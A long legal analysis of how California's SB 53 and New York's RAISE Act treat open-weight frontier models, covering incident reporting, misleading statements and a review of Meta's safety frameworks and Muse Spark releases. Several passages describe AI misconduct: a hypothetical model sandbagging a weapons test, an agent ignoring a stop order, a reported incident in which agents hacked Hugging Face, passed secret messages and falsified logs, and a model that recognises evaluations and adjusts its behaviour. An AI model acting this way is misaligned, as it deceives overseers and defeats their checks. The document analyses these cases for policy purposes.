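A large developer's framework must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The criteria might be a certain amount of additional computing, a given improvement on dangerous-capability tests, or a new kind of output. For open weights, good criteria would also include changes to the model's refusals and the first public release of any version's weights.

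The developer must follow its own test for when a modification is substantial, but it is less clear whether that test also binds the state. Suppose a framework treats a modification as substantial only if it doubles the computing used for training. The developer could argue that lawmakers left the choice of test to it. The attorney general could reply that the framework only has to describe the developer's method, while the duty to report is in a separate provision that uses the ordinary meaning of "substantially modified". The attorney general's view seems right, because otherwise a developer could set a test that no update would ever meet. A reasonable test, applied consistently, would still help the developer in a close case.

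New York's requirement to describe the method "in detail" gives its regulator more reason to reject a vague answer such as "we consider all relevant factors". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make as it implements its law. Smaller developers don't need a framework, so they have to apply the statute's wording without a published test.

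Developers can also change their tests for what counts as a substantial modification. *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces a changelog showing that Anthropic revised its compliance framework in March, June and July 2026. The listed changes mainly concern risk thresholds rather than this test, but a developer could revise the test in the same way. The three earlier versions were no longer on the hosting portal when the study collected its data. If a developer removed an old framework, outsiders would struggle to check whether a model update needed a report under the test then in force. Neither law expressly requires developers to keep old versions online.

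### False and misleading statements

All frontier developers may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The bans cover blog posts, interviews and model cards as well as transparency reports. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) warns that misleading disclosures may now lead to civil liability.

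The exception for honest mistakes requires that the developer made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe but never tested it would probably fail the second requirement. A developer that tested carefully but missed an unknown attack method would have a good defence.

A claim about a hosted model can become misleading when the developer publishes the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that mitigations and safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI", the company's own service. Because the claim is limited to that service, it would remain accurate even if Meta later published the same weights. If a developer had written only that its safeguards made the model's risk acceptable, and left that claim unchanged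 after publishing the weights, downloaders would reasonably think it applied to their copies.

Model cards raise another difficulty because users copy them. Suppose a developer writes in a model card that its model refuses requests for help with biological weapons. Someone else then trains the refusals away and uploads the altered model with the original card. The card is wrong about the altered model, but the developer wrote it about the original and didn't attach it to the altered one. The developer shouldn't be responsible for that use of the card.

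The wording of a published statement determines whether it covers copies that users have altered. If a developer writes that its model "refused 98% of our test requests in October 2026", the statement describes one test of one version, and later changes by users can't make it false. But a claim that the model "cannot help anyone make a biological weapon" also covers altered copies, so it would be misleading from the start if the developer knew how easily users could remove the refusals.

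The laws are less clear about a statement that was reasonable at release but later proves wrong. A developer might claim that its safeguards resist fine-tuning, and a researcher might publish a way around them six months later. The attorney general could argue that the developer repeats the claim every day it leaves the card online, and that doing so is no longer reasonable. The developer could reply that it made the statement once, in good faith, and that neither law requires it to correct old statements. The words "shall not make" support the developer, but repeating the claim in a new post would be a new statement. Adding a dated correction to the card would take little effort and would warn new readers, though not people who see only old copies.

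Developers can reduce the legal risk by writing less, and many already do. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contain general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested the model or when its safeguards fail. Such a warning is unlikely to be false, but it does little to help someone decide whether to build on the model. Large developers can't rely on warnings alone because they must summarise their assessments and results.

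To keep safety information attached to the right model, Chae and colleagues suggest cryptographically signed model cards and machine-readable records that follow a model through later changes. If a signature also covered a digital fingerprint of the weights, a user could check whether the card was written for that exact file, but neither law requires any of these measures.

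## What counts as a reportable incident once the weights are public?

A frontier developer must still report critical safety incidents after it publishes a model's weights. But few events involving a downloaded copy will qualify, and the developer may never hear about those that do. It is also unclear whether the original developer has to report incidents involving a copy that somebody has altered.

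Both laws use the same definition. The California Legislature lists four kinds of incident:

1. unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

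Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that only deception can count as an incident without actual harm. An alarming discovery about a published model is therefore usually not an incident. If a researcher shows that a downloaded model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer does not have to report it, because the model has neither hurt anyone nor deceived its developer.

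### Theft and tampering

Once the weights are public, downloading them is no longer unauthorized. That removes the case that worries closed developers most, but others remain.

The clearest example is tampering with the official copy of the weights. Suppose an intruder breaks into the developer's account on a hosting site and replaces the weights with a version that gives dangerous medical advice. A clinic downloads the file, follows the model's advice and injures a patient. The developer must report this because the change was unauthorized and led to an injury.

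The intruder might instead alter the copy on the clinic's computer. The developer's licence may let anyone modify the weights, but the clinic never let the intruder modify its copy. The laws don't specify whose authorization matters. Modifying the copy without the clinic's authorization should count as unauthorized, because the definition refers to the weights of a frontier model without requiring that the developer hold them.

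When someone steals weights shortly before a planned release, it can be hard to tell whether the theft caused a later injury. Suppose a thief takes the weights in May and the developer publishes them in June. If the thief uses them to injure someone in May, the injury results from the theft. If the injury happens in July, the developer can argue that the thief could have downloaded the weights anyway.

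It is harder to say whether breaking a licence makes a modification "unauthorized", which matters because a single injury is enough for this category. For example, a user might remove the model's refusals when the licence forbids it, get instructions for a bomb and injure a neighbour. On a literal reading, the modification was unauthorized because the developer had refused permission for it, so the developer must report the injury. On a narrower reading, supported by the nearby word "exfiltration", "unauthorized" refers to a breach of security, and someone who changes a file on their own computer has at most breached a contract.

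The narrower reading seems better. Under the literal reading, a developer with a strict licence would have to report the neighbour's injury, while one with a permissive licence such as MIT would not, so developers would have a reason to drop restrictions on misuse. Still, neither law defines "unauthorized", and California's rule of liberal construction gives the state some support for the literal reading.

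Even the literal reading doesn't cover every breach of a licence, because the current laws, unlike the repealed New York text, don't list unauthorized use. Someone who runs an unaltered model for a purpose the licence forbids has not modified it, and had permission to download it. This might change if the licence ends automatically when someone breaks it, since any later access would then lack permission.

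Financial loss alone never makes theft or tampering reportable. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that includes property damage, but that definition helps determine which employees the section protects and doesn't change what the developer must report.

### Catastrophic harm

Harm from a catastrophic risk is the category that most clearly still applies once the weights are public, because the developer doesn't have to be running the model when the harm occurs. But the harm counts only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis shows that an earlier draft set the threshold for deaths at more than 100.

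The harm must also come from a single incident. Suppose 30 unrelated criminals each run their own copy of a model, and each causes $50 million in damage. The total is $1.5 billion, but no single attack comes near the threshold. If one copy spreads through thousands of companies without human supervision and causes the same total damage, that is probably a single incident. Downloadable weights make the first pattern easier because the criminals don't need a common supplier that could notice them all.

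It is less clear how to treat an attack that fails by luck. An attacker might use a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and release it in a crowded station, where good ventilation limits the toll to 12 injuries. The more natural reading is that the category doesn't cover this attack, because a risk normally materializes when the feared outcome happens, which here means more than 50 casualties. Arnold and Llerena also treat the category as requiring harm on that scale. Under this reading, the state might get no mandatory report of a chemical attack that nearly killed hundreds. One could argue instead that the risk of mass death materialized when the attacker released the agent, and that the category sets no minimum for the resulting "harm".

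The developer also needs to connect the harm to its model. A company that hosts its model can search its logs for the attacker's requests, but an open-weight developer depends on what investigators find on the attacker's computer and are willing to share.

### Loss of control

The loss-of-control category doesn't specify whose control it means. If it means the developer's, the category produces strange results for open weights. The developer arguably lost control of every copy on the day of release, which would make any injury a copy causes reportable. But one could also argue that a developer can't lose control it has already given up, in which case no such injury would be reportable under this category.

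It makes more sense to ask whether the person running the copy lost control of it. The definition of catastrophic risk supports this, because it refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The definition of a reportable incident mentions neither users nor developers, so the omission of users doesn't favour either reading.

Suppose a chemical plant runs a downloaded model as an agent that adjusts valves. The operator orders the agent to stop, but it continues and a worker is burned. The incident qualifies, even though only one person was hurt, because the operator lost control of the model and it injured someone. If the agent had opened the wrong valve by mistake and stopped when told to, the same injury would not have involved a loss of control.

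The loss-of-control category excludes most deliberate misuse, because an attacker whose fine-tuned copy does what the attacker wants is in control of it. Arnold and Llerena say that loss of control is hard to define and prove, and argue that developers should have to report it even when it causes no harm.

### Deception

The deception category fits downloaded copies worst, because it requires the model to deceive "the frontier developer" in order to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. A copy that falsifies its records to fool a bank has not deceived the developer. A user who trains away the refusals defeats the developer's safeguards without any deception by the model.

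The developer might still discover deception involving a published model in two situations. One is when the developer keeps using the model itself. If it publishes the weights in June and finds in August that its own copy has been falsifying test logs, it may have to report this, provided the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The release strengthens the case that the risk has increased, because the public copies may behave the same way.

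In the other case, the model deceived the developer before release. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of its knowledge of biological weapons so that the developer judges it safe to publish. The exception for evaluations wouldn't apply, because the developer designed the test to measure knowledge, not to elicit deception. If outsiders later found the hidden ability in a downloaded copy, the developer might have to report the deception. It would first need evidence that the model had done badly on purpose, since a badly designed test could produce the same low score.

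One public incident has already tested how demanding this category is in California. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report the attack. They thought the agents might have used deception, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury.

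On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told an Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. More evidence of deception emerged after the hearing. According to the news site Mission Local, the research group METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

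That was one official's view of one case, given about two weeks before METR's report, and it doesn't bind a court. But it suggests that Cal OES reads the definition narrowly. If strangers had run the same agents from downloaded weights, the argument for reporting it would have been even weaker, because the falsified logs would have belonged to the strangers, not the developer.

### Copies that somebody else has altered

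A developer must report an incident only if it pertains to "one or more of its frontier models". Many serious incidents with open weights would involve a copy that someone else has fine-tuned, so the developer's duty to report them depends largely on whether that copy still counts as its model for this purpose.

On the narrow reading, a developer doesn't have to report an incident involving an altered copy. The word "its" limits the duty to models the developer made, and whoever altered the copy made a different one. The developer never tested that version and may not know it exists. It would also be odd to require a company to explain the behaviour of software that a stranger has rebuilt.

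On the broad reading, the incident pertains to the developer's model because the altered copy came from it. "Pertaining to" is a looser standard than "caused by". The definition also treats unauthorized modification of weights as a possible incident, so an altered model cannot automatically fall outside the duty. Both legislatures also wrote in their findings that incident reporting helps the state monitor what happens after deployment, much of which involves altered copies when the weights are open.

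The broad reading is stronger, at least where the alteration is modest. California lawmakers twice declined the trade groups' request to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. The narrow reading would also often leave nobody required to report, because a typical fine-tuner is probably not a frontier developer and a company that only hosts the copy certainly isn't.

Reporting also places little burden on the developer, because a report is short and filing one isn't an admission of fault. Under the New York State Assembly's bill, a large developer may blame someone else for the harm, but that doesn't remove the duty to report.

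At some point, the connection between a derived model and the original becomes too weak for an incident to be reportable, but neither law specifies where. If an outside company uses a published model's answers to train a new model from scratch, the new model contains none of the original weights, and an incident involving it hardly pertains to the original. A model that someone has merged with several others, or trained further for months, falls somewhere between that case and the original model.

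### When the deadlines begin

California gives the developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. The California Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis incorrectly describes this as 15 days from the incident itself. With downloaded weights, the developer could discover an incident months after it happens.

The law doesn't define discovery. A developer might know for weeks that an attack happened before it learns that its model was involved or that the damage exceeded $1 billion. The reporting period should begin when the developer knows enough to recognise a critical safety incident, since that is what it has to discover.

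New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. The text joins these triggers with "or" and doesn't specify which applies if they fall on different days. The earlier date should count, because otherwise a developer could extend the deadline by postponing its decision.

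Both states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. This notice does not clearly replace the report to the state office, so a careful developer would do both. The emergency rule applies only when a critical safety incident has already occurred. If a developer learns that someone is about to use its model in a first attack, neither law requires it to warn the police, because nobody has been hurt yet.

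### An attack the developer reads about in the news

Suppose a large developer publishes a frontier model's weights in January 2027. On Monday 1 March, criminals release an agent built on a fine-tuned copy. The agent spreads from company to company without supervision and locks their files.

At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March, the developer's staff read in a newspaper that investigators suspect its model. The newspaper puts the damage at $300 million. At noon on Friday 5 March, a security firm sends the developer weights recovered from an infected server, which closely match the published ones. Insurers now estimate the damage at $1.2 billion. The safety committee meets at 5 p.m. on Tuesday 9 March and decides that a critical safety incident has occurred.

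Assuming that an altered copy counts, the deadline depends on which of these events starts the period:

| Event that starts the period | New York deadline | California deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article, 3 March | 9 a.m., Saturday 6 March | 18 March |
| Recovered weights and new estimate, 5 March | Noon, Monday 8 March | 20 March |
| Committee's decision, 9 March | 5 p.m., Friday 12 March | 24 March |

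Friday's evidence should start both reporting periods. On Wednesday the developer had only a suspicion about the model and a damage estimate below the threshold. By Friday it had good evidence on both points, so waiting for the committee should not extend either deadline. The New York report would then be due the day before the committee meets.

If the agent had disabled hospital equipment and was still spreading on Friday, the developer would have to tell an appropriate authority by noon on Saturday. Neither law makes an exception when the police already know about the attack from the news, and the developer may have new information for them about how the model works.

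"Discovering" and "learning" both seem to require actual knowledge, so the periods would not begin if nobody at the developer saw the article or heard from the security firm. A court might be less forgiving if staff deliberately avoided the news, but neither law addresses that.

### No duty to monitor, recall, patch or warn

Neither law expressly requires a developer to look for incidents involving downloaded copies. But if a large developer promises in its framework to check news reports and security forums every week, it must do so. A smaller frontier developer has no framework, so it can wait for someone to tell it about an incident.

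After an incident, the developer must report to the state, but neither law requires it to take down its download page, publish a corrected version or warn the people who run copies. It could not recall the copies, but it could still issue a warning. In the March example, the developer could tell other companies how to recognise the altered agent, but a short report to the state would be enough to meet its reporting duty.

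Other laws might require more, and both acts preserve those duties. An injured company could therefore argue that the developer was negligent in failing to warn. A large developer's own framework might also promise warnings.

The state offices may not fill the gap either. California's law lets officials send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. New York's office may send them to other government bodies. Neither list includes the companies that host or use a model, although they are often the only ones who can switch off a dangerous copy of an open-weight model. Arnold and Llerena recommend letting governments share information with vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

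California may expand the reporting duty, since the recommendations that the Governor of California announced in November 2026 would broaden incident reporting.

### What goes into a report

Both states' reporting forms must include four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a frontier model.

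The last item shows that lawmakers had incidents inside laboratories in mind. No item covers whether the weights were public, which version was involved or whether someone had altered it. A developer can include these facts in its description, but the laws don't expressly require them. If it later learns more, it "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to.

Arnold and Llerena criticise how little the state would learn from such reports. They would want to know, among other things, how the company detected the incident, whether it had seen similar ones and whether any harm was continuing. For an open-weight model, the most useful addition would be a digital fingerprint of the altered file, which hosts could use to find and block identical copies. New York's office could request this fingerprint, because its rulemaking power covers further information after an incident. According to the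 Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Reports from the public and about smaller models

Members of the public can also report incidents. Their reports matter more for open weights than for hosted models, because a hospital, a cloud company or an independent researcher will often see the problem before the developer does. The offices must review reports from frontier developers, but they only "may" review those from the public. Neither law requires them to tell the developer about a public report, so the state could have a hospital's report before the developer's own deadline has begun.

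SB 53 also encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold, but New York's law does not. None of the open-weight models with published training figures reaches the threshold, so California may get only voluntary reports about them from developers. SB 53 encourages these reports only from frontier developers, so a company whose models all fall below the threshold would have to use the public channel.

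Voluntary reports also don't fit the legal definitions well. A critical safety incident normally involves a frontier model, so a developer can't easily explain why an incident with a smaller model qualifies. The confidentiality rule for reports of critical safety incidents probably covers voluntary reports, because the provision inviting them uses that term for incidents with smaller models, but a developer might still worry that it doesn't.

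Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The exemption lets officials refuse a request for a report, but it doesn't stop the developer or a member of the public from publishing what they know.

### The reporting channels so far

California is accepting confidential reports from developers and the public through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The page doesn't give the number of reports received.

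New York's reporting system is less complete. The new office, DIGIT, opened its RAISE Portal on 10 November 2026 for large developers to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The Department of Financial Services says the public will be able to report incidents once the law takes effect. Spangler reported the office's first full-time hire only in September, so it may have few people to review the reports that arrive in January. The attorney general has a separate portal where AI workers can confidentially report unsafe conduct (Laguerre, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*, 2026).

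Neither state appears to have published incident figures by early December 2026. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

Cal OES must send annual reports to the Legislature and the governor starting on 1 January 2027, and New York's office must send them to the governor and legislative leaders starting on 1 January 2028. Both must anonymize and aggregate the incident information. That may hide details that matter for open weights, because if only one or two developers have published a frontier model's weights, even describing the model as downloadable could identify the company. A count of zero would also be hard to interpret, since developers might have had no qualifying incidents, missed those involving downloaded copies or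 failed to report them.

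## What has Meta published?

Meta has published a safety framework under three successive names, several reports on its hosted Muse Spark models, and an announcement and model card for Muse Spark Open, the version anyone can download. In the framework it adopted in April 2026, Meta commits to testing what attackers could do by training a model further and to updating a model's report when it opens the weights, which is more than either law requires for open releases. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open in October, it said the model had met the framework's thresholds but left the results to the model card and a later full report.

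### The framework in force when SB 53 began

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, nearly eight months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta described version 1.1 as a first iteration that it expected to update.

For each catastrophe Meta wanted to prevent, its experts wrote "threat scenarios", such as a small group with little skill making a known biological weapon. Meta then tested whether a model could help carry them out and used the results to assign the model one of three risk levels. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and the company couldn't mitigate the risk. If the model only gave attackers significant help, Meta would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk.

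"Uniquely enable" is a demanding test, and arguably a poor one for open weights. Once any company has published a model that can carry out a scenario, later models that can do the same are no longer unique. On that reading, one dangerous release by a competitor would have relaxed Meta's strictest rule for every later model. Under both state laws, by contrast, a developer can't discount dangerous information on the grounds that another foundation model already provides it.

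The framework's examples of mitigations also suited hosted models better. They included fine-tuning, filtering out misuse, screening users against sanctions lists, blocking some countries and releasing a model in stages. Of these, only the fine-tuning remains in a downloaded copy.

This was the framework that stood on 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it, has no entry between 3 February 2025 and 7 April 2026. (The log doesn't list version 1.1 separately, so it may leave out small revisions.)

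If Meta was already a large frontier developer in January, the 2025 text had gaps. It did not cover radiological or nuclear weapons, or models that evade human control, which is one of the statute's three routes to catastrophe. The log also lists incident response and internal-use risk reports among the April 2026 additions, though SB 53 had required frameworks to cover both since January. However, Meta didn't need a framework if it had not yet begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Other policies it had published might also have covered some of what was missing.

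### The April 2026 rewrite

On 7 April 2026, Meta renamed the framework, added loss of control as a third area of risk, and changed the test and the response for each risk level.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Response: "Stop" | Continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Response: "Develop with Mitigations" |
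| High | The model gives significant help towards a threat scenario. Response: "Do not release" | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Response: "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate or lower | The model doesn't give that much help. Response: "Release" | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. Response: "Deploy" |

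The new tests are stricter in one respect. A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome, so it can reach the upper levels even when attackers have other options. The responses, however, are less strict. For high-risk models, they differ less than their labels do, because under both versions Meta could release a model once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. The change is larger for critical models, because Meta may now continue developing a model it would previously have stopped, as long as it judges the risk acceptable.

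The words "in the planned deployment" mean that a model's risk rating can depend on whether Meta hosts it or publishes its weights. Suppose a model would uniquely enable an attack unless Meta filtered every request. It might be rated high risk as a hosted service, because the filters can reduce the risk, but it would be rated critical as a download, because no filter comes with it. The framework therefore allows Meta to keep hosting a model that it is not allowed to publish.

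SB 53 requires a justification for a material modification, and Meta promises in its framework to record one in the change log for every update. The April entry describes the changes in some detail but gives no reasons for them. A day later, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". It explained that more advanced models need tests of how they behave when they have greater autonomy, which is a reason for adding loss of control. It gave no specific reason for replacing "Stop" and "Do not release", the two changes that most needed one. The post may be enough legally, because the statute sets no standard for a justification.

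### What the April framework promises for open releases

Meta says it applies the same standards to open models, closed models, and models that outside developers reach through a controlled interface. Under its framework, the tests depend on the kind of release. For a hosted model, Meta's testers imitate attackers who can only send requests, including those with sophisticated ways of tricking the model. If Meta is considering an open release, they also imitate attackers who can train the model further.

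Meta also promises to train the model in the dangerous subject before publishing any weights, to estimate the most capability a downloader could get from it. If the model is above the computing threshold, the state could enforce that promise. Meta may also test a version trained never to refuse.

Under Meta's cybersecurity rules, the result can depend on the kind of release. Meta first gives the model simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target and few defences, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and won't proceed with that deployment until the model has taken harder tests. One requires it to break into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, and another requires it to exploit a critical flaw in popular software.

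Suppose a model, in the form Meta would host, solves 60% of the simple puzzles in every category, but solves 80% in one category after Meta fine-tunes it for hacking. These rules would allow Meta to launch the hosted service, but would require it to run the harder tests before offering the model for download.

The figures for biological weapons are less helpful. For a model above the moderate level, Meta gives an illustrative minimum on BioTIER, a set of requests that could support the making of such weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods to get around its refusals. A company that can suspend an account after the first few attempts might tolerate the second figure. But an attacker who has downloaded the weights can keep trying, and a model that just meets the minimum could give unsafe answers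 to 60% of requests that use these methods. Meta says it may raise the minimum where the deployment increases the risk, but it sets no figure for refusals after somebody has fine-tuned the model.

To assess the risk of loss of control, Meta first checks whether a model has basic abilities, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If it does, Meta looks at how the model tends to behave. Its illustrative limits are a score of at least 40% on the honesty test MASK and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. Meta expects loss of control to be about equally likely under any kind of deployment, including use inside the company, but it expects weapons and hacking risks to come mainly from people misusing a released model.

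Meta also promises to update a model's "preparedness report" promptly when circumstances materially change its risk assessment, and gives a move from a closed deployment to an open release as its example. This promise matters for Muse Spark Open because the two laws probably don't require a new report when a developer publishes the unchanged weights of a hosted model.

The framework also covers some models that the laws do not. It applies to any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and to models trained with less compute if they are likely to be as advanced as one Meta has already found capable of contributing to a catastrophe. Under a rule like this, a developer with a very efficient training method could fall outside the statutes and still have to publish a report.

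One weakness is that Meta doesn't yet test for radiological and nuclear weapons, which it treats as an emerging area. Its reason is that attackers lack materials more than they lack expert information. That judgement about risk may well be right, but both laws include these weapons in their definitions of catastrophic risk. A short explanation of why Meta doesn't test for them might satisfy California's law, but would be less likely to satisfy New York's, which has stricter wording.

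According to the section on whistleblowers, Meta was still "developing further protocols" in April for employees to report catastrophic dangers, anonymously if they wished. Three months earlier, SB 53 had begun requiring large frontier developers to provide an anonymous channel. Meta already had a general whistleblower policy, which may have met the requirement.

### Muse Spark as a hosted model

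Muse Spark, the first model Meta released under the new framework, began running in the Meta AI assistant in April 2026. Meta tested it before and after adding safeguards, using thousands of scenarios designed to expose weaknesses. Fortune (2026) reported that the model refused 98% of requests on one benchmark related to biological weapons.

Meta concluded that the model lacked the abilities or tendencies required for its cybersecurity and loss-of-control threat scenarios. For chemistry and biology, it pointed to refusals instead, which implies that the model without safeguards was more dangerous in those areas than the product. Its conclusion that the risks were acceptable was expressly about release in Meta AI.

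Meta justified later versions with the same reasoning. In June, its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) assessed another version and judged "the same multi-layered mitigations" adequate, citing the model's refusals of hazardous chemistry and biology work. In July, Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. This was the version that reached Meta's high-risk threshold before mitigation.

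Meta described four layers of protection. It filtered the training data, trained the model to behave safely, put guardrails in the product, and monitored live traffic for unexpected problems. A downloaded copy has only the effects of the first two, which are in the weights. Whoever holds the copy can train back in some of the knowledge that the filtering kept out, and can remove the refusals. The guardrails and monitoring exist only where Meta or another host runs them. Meta does publish a guardrail program, LlamaFirewall, which a responsible business might install on its copy, but an attacker has no reason to.

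Outsiders have reached mixed conclusions about the hosted model. Apollo Research tested a version close to launch and found that it recognised evaluations more often than any other model the group had observed. It often identified scenarios as traps and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Meta's framework lists this ability as one that could make pre-release tests a poor guide to later behaviour. The problem is worse for tests of what a model tends to do than for tests of what it can do, though a model that recognises a test could also hide an ability.

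Muse Spark did better on a benchmark with 5,874 scenarios and 6,648 tools, which tests whether models choose dangerous tools under pressure, such as when their resources are limited. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Muse Spark was less inclined to harmful actions than other leading models. If it also recognised these scenarios as tests, the result may overstate its safety.

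Another outside review, *Muse Spark* (2026) by the Irish research group AIAL, assessed the summary of training data that Meta published for Muse Spark under European rules. It gave the summary the full 100 for completeness, 72 for transparency, 48 for usefulness and its lowest score, 35, for accessibility. Meta apparently supplied the required information, but in a form that people would struggle to find or use. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a summary of training data, so this criticism concerns Meta's openness, not its compliance with those laws.

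### The return to open weights

Meta built its reputation in AI on the downloadable Llama models, but in mid-2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as it pursued superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). Meta released Muse Spark in spring 2026 without public weights.

Meta changed direction in August 2026. It released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg explained the reasoning in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of more than 6,000 words. He proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and argues that trusting one very powerful institution to provide for everybody has not historically led to safe outcomes. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as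 Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* interpreted the essay as a direct attack on OpenAI and Anthropic.

The argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model as attackers and fix the flaws it finds. Meta makes this point in its framework and promises to study which side benefits more. The argument is weaker for biological weapons. If a model gives one small group the means to start an epidemic, millions of other people having the model doesn't help much unless they can use it to produce vaccines and treatments in time. Zuckerberg's case is also about who should hold powerful AI in general. The two laws concern what a developer knows about the risks of a particular model, so a company can accept his whole case and still test each model before publishing it.

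Muse Glimmer probably falls below the threshold of 10^26 operations. It has 30 billion parameters, and at that size Meta would have needed more than 500 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach the threshold. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, but the computing used to train Muse Spark probably doesn't count toward Glimmer's total unless Meta started from Muse Spark's weights.

Meta published the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, along with a model card. NVIDIA also offers the model through its own service. Its page for the model, *Muse Glimmer* (2026), lists intended uses that include coding agents, planning, and reading screenshots and documents. NVIDIA adds its own agreement for the version it hosts. The page notes that the base model is under Apache 2.0 and that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it.

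A Hugging Face user, arpecious, offers a model under a different name, *Optime 30B*, on a page that reproduces the Muse Glimmer card, with Meta's laboratory as the author. A visitor could easily assume that Meta's description applies to Optime 30B, whether or not anyone had altered the weights.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, about nine weeks after promising it. By then it was no longer the company's best model. Mixpeek, a software vendor, dates the hosted Muse Spark 1.3 to 2 September, and Meta launched a stronger series, Muse Wonder, three days before the open release. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, cited security and performance. This is consistent with the company's caution in 2025.

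Meta gave the framework its third name between July and October. It had evaluated Muse Spark 1.1 under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, but it evaluated the open model "in line with" the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement links to a separate post on developing capable models responsibly for the new framework and the special considerations that open weights raise, but doesn't itself give the new thresholds, explain how they differ from April's or justify a change. A new title alone would not be a material modification. If Meta also changed the thresholds or the rules on open release, and is a large frontier developer, it had 30 days to publish the new text with its reasons.

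The weights come under the Muse Model License, which has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers use the model for free. That wording implies some businesses will need a different arrangement. The licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's Apache licence.

The table compares the announcement on Meta's research site with the seven basic items and four summaries that a large developer must publish for a frontier model. It does not cover the model card, which is on Hugging Face.

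| Required information | In Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|
| Developer's website | Present |
| A way to contact the developer | Partial: links to Meta's social media accounts and to a public forum, but no contact address |
| Release date | Present: 15 October 2026 |
| Supported languages | Absent |
| Supported kinds of output | Partial: Meta calls the model "natively multimodal" without separating what it takes in from what it produces |
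| Intended uses | Present: coding and agentic work, including long tasks |
| Restrictions on use | Partial: the licence's name and a mention of commercial terms |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Partial: an evaluation under the framework, "covering the most severe risks" |
| Results of those assessments | Partial: the model met the thresholds for release, with no figures |
| Extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | Absent |
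| Other steps taken under the framework | Partial: additional safety training |

The announcement would not be an adequate transparency report by itself. Its most serious omission is whether any independent evaluator tested the weights before the release became irreversible.

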